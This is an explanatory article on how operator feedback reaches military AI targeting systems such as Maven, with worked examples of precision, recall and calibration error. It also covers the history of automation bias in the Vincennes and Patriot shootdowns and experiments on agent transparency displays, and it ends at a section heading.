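# Operator feedback in deployed military AI: what users see, what they report and how systems change

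## What operators see and what happens to their feedback

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in imagery, rank possible targets, draft intelligence reports and help plan operations. The software's output usually goes first to an operator, the service member or analyst who uses it in military work and may accept, correct or ignore it. In the United States, much of this work runs through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command, which every US combatant command uses, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

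Commanders rely on operators to catch the system's errors, and developers want the corrections so that they can improve it. This requires a feedback loop in which an operator's correction reaches a record, a model or a requirement, and the resulting change gets back to the operator. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out that testing has focused on the performance and reliability of the technical artifact and neglected its integration with operators, which may also affect performance.

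### One detection, from drone to decision

Suppose a drone films a road at dusk, and its video goes to an object-detection model, a program trained on labelled pictures to find and name objects in new ones. In one frame, the model finds a patch of pixels that resembles the military trucks in its training pictures. It outputs the corners of a rectangle, the label "military truck" and the number 0.87. The number is a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. A calibrated score matches how often outputs with that score are right, so about 87 of every hundred boxes labelled "military truck" and scored 0.87 would contain one. Many models produce scores well above or below the actual rate.

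Software then compares the score with a threshold and displays only the boxes that meet it. This box does, so on Maven the operator would see it in yellow around the vehicle in the live video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. From the same interface, a user can validate the label, select the target, compare nearby strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch its effects. Smaller units may work from a handheld map. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an Army research project in which a drone searches an area on its own and sends its detections to a soldier's device, where the soldier chooses which one to nominate for engagement. The Army had not yet fielded that technology in August 2025.

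Several people usually make separate decisions between the appearance of the box and a strike. An analyst judges whether the vehicle is a military truck. Others decide exactly where it is, whether it is a lawful target, how it ranks against other targets and which unit should fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes this sequence in Army exercises with Maven. The score of 0.87 is relevant only to the analyst's question and doesn't indicate who is in the vehicle.

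### How anyone can tell whether the model is right

Ground truth is the real state of affairs against which people judge an output. If a patrol walks up to the boxed vehicle and finds a farmer's hay lorry, the ground truth is "hay lorry". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, uses the term more narrowly to mean the labels attached to the images in a training or test dataset. The difference matters for feedback because a label is somebody's judgement. When an operator's correction enters the dataset, developers train the model to agree with the operator, and later tests may score it against the operator's view, whether or not anybody checked the vehicle in person.

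With ground truth in hand, two figures sum up a detector's work. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct: if the model draws 90 boxes in a week and 72 of them hold military trucks, its precision is 72/90, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of the real objects that the model detects: if 100 military trucks used the road that week and the model boxed 72 of them, its recall is 72 per cent. In symbols, with TP for true positives (correct boxes), FP for false positives (boxes on the wrong thing) and FN for false negatives (trucks without a box):

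precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A higher threshold generally removes false boxes but adds missed trucks, so a team can often improve one figure while worsening the other. The 18 false boxes appear on the operator's screen, where someone can reject them, but the 28 missed trucks are unmarked, so the feedback will not include them unless someone searches the video again.

Both figures also apply only to particular conditions. Drift is a change in the incoming data or the world that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, a model trained on summer pictures may begin to miss white-roofed trucks when snow covers the road. The cause can be as minor as a dirty camera lens, which the Department of Defense gives as an example of a new condition that may degrade an AI component. The department also lists frequent software updates among the sources of drift.

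### Four things a response can change

Suppose a model labels a vehicle as a military truck, but an analyst looks at the box drawn around it, sees bales on the flatbed and concludes that it is a hay lorry. The analyst's response can change the decision at hand, the database record, the model or the system requirement, but changing one does not necessarily change the others.

The decision on the target comes first and fastest. If the analyst dismisses the box or a superior refuses approval, nobody fires. The time they have varies by unit and target but tends to be getting shorter. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US military. Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes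 in an exercise, and that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Probasco puts the targeting cell of one Army corps at roughly 20 people. If a cell of that size made all 1,000 decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which would leave no time to explain a rejection.

Operators may also never submit a correction because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it did not flag, despite evidence to the contrary. An analyst who can see the hay bales but still confirms "military truck" because the model applied that label shows this bias. (The Department of Defense uses the term more broadly, to include consistent underestimates of a system's dependability as well as overestimates.) When operators have this bias, the database fills with confirmations, and the model will appear to work well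 to a maintainer who reads them later.

Software can be set up to record operators' decisions. Palantir's *Alerting workflow*, general product documentation with no specific tie to Maven, says that clicking an accept or reject button typically stores the user, the time, the alert, the decision and, optionally, an explanation. Without the explanation, this takes the user only a click, but a bare "reject" is ambiguous. The analyst may have meant that the vehicle was not a truck, that it was a civilian truck, or that it was the right truck but out of range, already destroyed or too close to a school. An engineer who treated every rejection as a detection error would train the model to overlook real trucks. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, a guide to engineering practice in civilian machine learning, advises developers to store the original input and output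 with the user's correction, a timestamp and the context, so that they can trace each correction to a model version. Without the image and the version, a maintainer can't tell what the analyst rejected or which version of the model produced it.

Somebody has to turn a correction into training data before it can change the model. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2024) built a civilian platform that does this in repeated rounds. A trained model draws boxes on unlabelled images, users correct the boxes, and the corrected labels are used to retrain the model, which leaves less to correct in the next round. Those users correct boxes to produce labels, whereas a military analyst does it to get on with the job, so someone else has to get the analyst's correction into the training data. Even in a commercial tool made for reviewing detections, marking a detection as incorrect and sending it for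 retraining are separate steps (Roboflow, *Detections feedback in Vision Events*).

The hay lorry image and the analyst's correction then follow roughly this route. They leave the operational network and reach a labelling team, where a labeller checks that the analyst was right. An engineer adds the picture to the training set, probably with many others, since one lorry seldom changes a model trained on thousands of vehicles. The engineer retrains the model, a tester checks it again, as the Department of Defense advises after any retraining, and the programme releases the new version to the field. The correction can stop at any of these points: nobody exports it, the labeller disagrees, the picture waits in a queue, or the new model recognises hay lorries but fails on something else. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production at the Army's 18th Airborne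 Corps, where company engineers worked beside the soldiers and collected their complaints, and presents it as unusually quick. Operators there sometimes switched an algorithm off when they noticed it losing accuracy, which protects the immediate decision but leaves no further outputs to correct.

Retraining will not resolve some complaints. A requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, which the military uses to buy and test it. One requirement for a vision model might be precision and recall above 85 per cent for "trucks". If the analyst needs to tell military trucks from farm lorries and the requirement does not distinguish them, a model that boxes every lorry on the road is working as specified, and an engineer may properly close the complaint without action. The analyst's problem then has to reach the people who write requirements, usually through the unit's leadership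 and a programme office, and they have to find the money and agree on a test. That can take years where the process is formal, though some programmes set short-term goals and revise them as they go. Rejecting individual detections, however many times, will not start this process unless somebody counts the rejections and recognises a pattern.

### Who can see what

Contracts, security rules and software settings vary, but the usual division is something like this.

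| Person or group | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The image, the box, the label, sometimes the score | The model's recent precision and recall; what became of earlier corrections |
| Commander | Nominated targets, their approval status, the forces available | The boxes that operators dismissed, and why |
| Team that maintains the model | Training data, labels, model versions, whatever logs arrive from the field | The tactical situation; ground truth for most field outputs |
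| Vendor | How its software runs and where users struggle | Operational data that the customer withholds; the inner workings of other firms' models |
| Independent tester | Labelled test data and results for each test condition | Everyday use between tests |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure, describes software that tracks targets across a board of columns from identification to strike. A user with an imagery analyst's permissions sees only columns such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". This limits the spread of secrets, but it would also hide the later column for battle damage assessment (the check after a strike), one of the few places where the analyst might learn what the vehicle really was.

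Other gaps arise where responsibility for a system is split between organisations. According to CSIS, from 2022 NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licences to Palantir's platform. Analysts therefore used Palantir's software to give feedback on NGA's models. A March 2026 memo ordered that all oversight of the Maven Smart System move to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

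The documentation for DataEval, a set of software tools for testing AI, describes the test engineer as a third party who is separate from the model's developers, works mainly on formal test events and then reports the results. This independence is deliberate and makes the report more credible, but the report covers only how the model performed during the test. Accreditation is further removed from daily use. NGA's scheme for imagery models evaluates how a programme develops and tests them, which is useful to know but doesn't show how a model performed on a particular road the night before.

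### Why the screen shows a score and not a record

Model status is what people know about a fielded model at a given moment, including its version, health, recent accuracy and test conditions. Operators seldom see much of it. In a brochure, Palantir lists the features of its target board, which include approvals, a change log, attached intelligence, warnings about the age of that intelligence and links to the no-strike list. It does not mention the recent accuracy of the model behind a detection. A brochure is weak evidence of what a product lacks, but it would be unsurprising if the board did not show this, because a record of a model's accuracy takes much more work to produce than a confidence score.

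The model computes the confidence score from the image along with the box, without anyone needing to know what is really on the road. A record of recent accuracy requires ground truth for a sample of recent outputs, and measuring recall also requires someone to search images in which the model found nothing. In war, people may not learn what a given vehicle was until weeks later, if at all. Dashboards can chart changes in the incoming data without ground truth, but a change in the data only suggests that accuracy has changed.

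Small samples add to the problem. If reviewers can check only 20 of the model's detections in snow and find 16 correct, the sample precision is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with such a sample, runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. An operator who saw "80 per cent in snow" might rely on that figure far more than the sample justifies. Each new version of the model also starts with no field record, so a programme that updates every 90 days repeatedly loses part of what it learned about the previous version.

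People other than the operator tend to hold the information that does exist. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, lists some grounds for trusting a system that describes the current situation, including the origin of the data, validation, calibration and performance across contexts. The maintenance team and the tester hold most of this information. A model card, a short document with the key facts about a model, could give the operator some of it, but a card written at release will not cover later conditions such as snow.

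This leaves operators without all they need for calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its dependability in the case at hand warrants. An analyst has calibrated trust if she accepts most boxes at noon but checks every one at dusk because the model errs more often then. A score of 0.87 helps her do this only if it means the same thing at both times, and she can't tell from the score whether it does. The Department of Defense tells testers to measure operators' trust under different conditions and compare it with the system's performance. It also wants testers and users to agree on performance thresholds that trigger intervention once a system is in the field. A user who sees only single scores can't tell when the model's performance has crossed a threshold.

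## Air defence and the study of trust in automation, 1983 to 2010

Air-defence crews had to decide how far to trust a machine's output decades before machine learning reached the battlefield. Their systems used rules written by engineers to classify radar contacts by speed, height, course and radio signals. Like an analyst looking at a truck that software has boxed in an image, the crews had to accept or reject a label quickly, usually without knowing how often such labels were right.

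### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely controls the process by hand will need those skills just when something unusual is happening.

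When engineers automate a decision because a computer can weigh more information in less time, the operator can't check the answer by working it out again and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The scheduled flight to Dubai was running 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the *Vincennes* destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances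 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that tracked aircraft and controlled the ship's missiles.

The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens. Each aircraft appeared as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction, and an operator could attach a short text label. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, someone had to read its altitude on a small display at an individual console and compare it with the previous reading from memory.

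The airliner was wrongly labelled an F-14. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). About three minutes after take-off, an operator briefly read a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner sent a civilian code throughout. The operator had selected the airliner's track, but the area his equipment queried did not move with the track. He had left that area set on the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screen. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that this entry formed "a positive, authoritative identification". Officers who later looked at the screen saw a colleague's mistaken judgement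 displayed alongside accurate radar data.

From then on, most of the crew believed a fighter was approaching. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. In the last minute a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The aircraft was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

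Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the possible threat to deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive with so little time left. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The inquiry suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action.

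The machine's data were right and the crew acted against them, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. They relied too heavily on one another's reports and on a label that one of them had entered. The case also shows how unreliable operators' own accounts can be as feedback. After the engagement the crew reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the tapes, it reached that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. When Fogarty's findings came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public account had repeated the claim of a dive. Several witnesses sincerely agreed on the false account, and investigators needed the tapes to correct it.

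### Misuse, disuse and the first experiments

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave psychologists the common vocabulary they had lacked for describing how people go wrong with automation. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting or disabling it, often after many false alarms. "Abuse" occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it will affect the people who work with it. The last term puts some of the responsibility on people who never sit at the console, such as a manager who contributes to disuse by giving a tired crew an alarm that often goes off falsely.

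Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured misuse in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simple computer flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that told them when a gauge needed a response and what to do. The gauges were always right and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Skitka and her colleagues called these misses errors of omission. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid's recommendation about 65 per cent of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

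Students in a laboratory have less training than a missile crew and much less at stake, so these percentages do not transfer to a control station, but the direction of the effect has held up better. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* remembered a dive. Skitka's group also found in 2000 that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone, which weakens the case for counting a second person at the same screen as an independent check. Holding students accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce errors.

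### Why most alarms can be false

An operator can also lose trust in an alarm that performs well by ordinary standards. Suppose a radar network follows 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile. An alarm catches 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 per cent

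The alarm's recall is 95 per cent, but its precision is only 4.5 per cent because the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile, is one in a thousand. With so many harmless tracks, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are hostile tracks. Catching every hostile track would raise precision only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to about 32 per cent.

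An operator working with this alarm sees about 22 alerts for each real threat. After a few hundred, most people will respond more slowly, check less carefully or turn the sound down. Their distrust is partly justified, since any one alert is probably false. But a flagged track is about 45 times as likely to be hostile as a track picked at random, so an operator who ignores the alarm loses useful information. If there is time, the sensible response is to treat an alert as a reason to look further, not as a reason to fire.

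The alarm's silence has the opposite effect. Of the 97,907 tracks the alarm leaves unflagged, five are hostile, or about one in 19,600. Operators who stop checking unflagged tracks will almost never find out that this was a mistake, so they will tend towards errors of omission while growing tired of the alarms.

Training can make the problem worse. In an exercise where 500 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same alarm will give 475 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms will be right. A crew trained this way will learn a level of trust that suits the exercise but is far too high when nearly all the aircraft are friendly.

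### Patriot in the Iraq war of 2003

Patriot batteries faced similar conditions in 2003. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and each battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where a radar picks up many more kinds of aircraft and mistakes are more likely, and the first guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

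In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic because intercepting a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step. The Army was very pleased with the result. Hawley warned of over-reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but the people developing the system and its training did not act on it. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier.

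On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. MIT Technology Review explained that Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The station showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the track and got no reply. Believing they were under attack, they fired, killing both airmen.

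The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the rules were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. They could have written narrower rules for the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

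Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. A minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would leave time for little more than reading the icon. US Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

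The second shootdown followed from a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that the system displayed as a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's reconstruction, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. One battery fired, and because there was no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted.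 He doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed both cases. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none had caused damage. But those engagements took place among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about 0.005 per cent of the flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise treats the war as a problem of picking a few real targets out of many potential false positives. Eleven engagements are too few to give a dependable error rate, and the count leaves out any misclassified aircraft that crews chose not to shoot at.

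The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were fighting. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

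According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem. Nobody put the findings into crew training, so crews never learned of a weakness they were supposed to guard against. The Army's own board criticised that training for its "rote drills".

### From more trust to better-fitting trust

John Lee and Katrina See described this failure more exactly in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They defined trust as an attitude, a person's belief that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. Besides calibration, the overall match between trust and dependability, Lee and See used two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust changes when the automation's capability changes, and specificity is how well that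 trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between moments. A Patriot operator with good specificity might trust the label "ballistic missile" but doubt the label "anti-radiation missile" when the system applies it near a busy friendly airfield.

They also described what people need to know to reach that point: how well the automation has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Patriot crews in 2003 lacked much of this knowledge. Their training had not taught them how often tests had produced wrong classifications, how broad the rules were or how poorly a mode meant for missile attacks suited crowded airspace. An order to trust the system could not make up for that, and an order to be sceptical would still have left crews unable to tell a good classification from a bad one.

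In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found over-reliance among experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They traced both problems to attention, which people withdraw from an automated task when other work competes for it. This explanation fits Rogers's case, since he left the air picture to others while he fought gunboats, though he relied on his crew rather than on automation. Researchers have since run similar experiments with advice from AI.

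### Patriot and Aegis compared

Training and instructions do little in the laboratory, but an armed service might do better over decades. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published in 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explores this by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, function by function. In both, operators can identify tracks by hand or have the system do it. Both can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire on their own at targets that meet set conditions, with a person able to halt the engagement. CSET describes Army practice as biased towards the system and says the Navy leaves more to the crew. It concludes that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation even when the technology is much the same.

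Both services changed their practice after their disasters. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track, and missile exercises in which some target drones behaved like airliners. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In 1990 the Office of Naval Research began TADMUS, a long research programme on how teams make tactical decisions under stress.

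The first change to Patriot came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in place. After the war, the U.S. Army said it was improving hardware, software and tactics. It added a coordination centre to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, and instructors began to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested new software about three years after the shootdowns, Hawley and his colleagues again saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them. The request to release the software mostly did not address those problems. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people out of their posts before they became proficient.

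The Navy's approach is plausibly safer, but the comparison cannot prove it, because it rests on two systems and a handful of accidents. Nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system has tracked in its more automatic modes, so their accident rates cannot be compared. The automation also differs. An Aegis crew can switch on separate rules for querying, identifying and discarding tracks, whereas Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also working without its main communications equipment and one set of IFF codes, a problem that different doctrine would not have fixed.

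The *Vincennes* fits the argument poorly. Its crew held the Navy's highest readiness ratings and had practised picking out attackers among other air traffic near a base in the Philippines, although they had missed two exercises because of an early deployment and one key officer had not finished qualifying. They still killed far more people than the Patriot crews did. CSET accepts that mishaps can still happen where an organisation works to reduce bias. The two disasters also call for different remedies. More reliance on the machine's data might have saved the airliner in 1988, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 needed to doubt what the machine displayed.

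*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation that covers both services. It blames the Pentagon's process for buying software, in which officials fix the requirements early, contractors build to them, and operators get a say only in late testing, when changes are expensive. On this account, the Army and Navy crews both inherited faults that users could have pointed out years earlier if asked. Hawley makes a similar complaint about Patriot, so the explanation need not rule out a poor training culture, but it weakens any claim that culture alone separates the two systems.

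An earlier Patriot failure supports that view. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Patriot's software kept time slightly inaccurately, and the error grew the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the fault and had already written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running so long without a restart.

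## Experiments on showing operators how far to trust an output

Patriot crews in 2003 could see what the system had concluded about an aircraft, but not how often such conclusions were wrong. Since 2014, researchers working with the US armed forces have tested whether better displays can provide this information, and whether some people are better than others at judging a machine's advice. Much of the evidence comes from students in simulators. Some studies also measure only how much people say they trust a system, which Lee and See had distinguished from how much they rely on it.

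### Three levels of display

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a model of what an agent should display to its operator. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. The model divides the information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action and the constraints on it. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

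If a robot carrying supplies turns off the road, for example, a level 1 display shows the new route. Level 2 adds the reason, an obstacle ahead. Level 3 adds that the detour will probably take ten minutes and use a fifth of the battery, and that the map of the area is poor. Chen and colleagues did not think an operator always needs all three levels. For an operator in a hurry, the proposed action and the projected outcome might be enough.

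They also expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, and did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, a sensible operator will trust it less. So an experiment in which trust rises whenever the display gets more detailed does not show that trust is better calibrated, because people may just like detailed displays.

### What each level added

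*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes built on the model, reports mixed results. In the first programme, participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while monitoring a robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. Each participant used four versions of the mule's display. Adding forecasts to the basic information and the reasons helped participants understand why the mule acted as it did and predict what it would do next. Adding marks for uncertainty brought no further benefit. Reported workload did not differ between the versions, and participants reported the most trust when the display showed all three levels of information. The effects were modest, and the experiment did not test whether participants would notice if the mule made a mistake.

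The second programme did test that. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had college students choose between plans that a simulated agent proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Some of the agent's recommendations were wrong. The students were best at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones when the screen showed all three levels, and they took no longer and reported no more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. The students again performed best with the fullest display, which now included uncertainty, but they took significantly longer to respond.

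Showing uncertainty may have helped here and not with the mule because these students had to choose a plan and could use information about which forecasts were uncertain. An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which the review also describes, is closer to the case of the analyst looking at boxed trucks. Its participants used an automated classifier to identify targets. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved their classifications but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

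In the third programme, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks, and a program called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third gave the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of routes without adding to their perceived workload. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit. People accepted RoboLeader's recommendations about as uncritically as they did with no explanation, and they reported more trust in it than people who saw only the reason.

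An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or thickened. Participants seem to have stopped evaluating the advice when they had to deal with this ambiguous detail alongside several other jobs, although they needed the detail to question the advice. In a second experiment, where RoboLeader's users could see information on both the original and the proposed route, explanations did little to help anyone and hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation that helps one operator can therefore worsen another's performance, and the same operator may need less explanation as he learns the area.

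Rajabiyazdi, who studied automation transparency at the University of Toronto, ran a meta-analysis of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Other reviewers have been more favourable. The studies can mix good designs with bad ones, so an inconclusive average is weak evidence against displays in general, but it counts against the assumption that showing operators more information is safer.

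### When a score of 0.9 means 0.7

A display that gives the chance of success helps only if the number is about right. The usual measure of how far a model's confidence scores are off is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the outputs into groups, or bins, with similar scores, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its outputs that proved right. The error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

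expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose a detector produces 100 outputs. It scores 60 of them at 0.9, and 42 of those (70 per cent) are right. It scores the other 40 at 0.6, and 24 of those (60 per cent) are right.

expected calibration error = (60/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0 = 0.12

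All of the calibration error comes from the high scores, which mark the outputs an operator is most likely to accept without checking. An engineer can remove the error by having the software display 0.7 wherever the model computes 0.9. The operator then sees scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and has little reason to treat the two groups differently. The original scores greatly overstated how well the detector could distinguish its correct outputs from its mistakes.

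A low calibration error can also mislead. A detector that scored all 100 of these outputs 0.66 would have an error of zero, since 66 are right, but the score would be useless for deciding which to check. Averaging across conditions can hide faults too. If outputs scored 0.8 are right 90 per cent of the time at noon and 70 per cent at dusk, with equal numbers of each, the bin as a whole looks perfectly calibrated, but the score is ten points too high for an analyst working at dusk. To find such faults, testers need to calculate the error separately for each condition, with enough checked outputs in each.

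### Measuring acceptance and rejection separately

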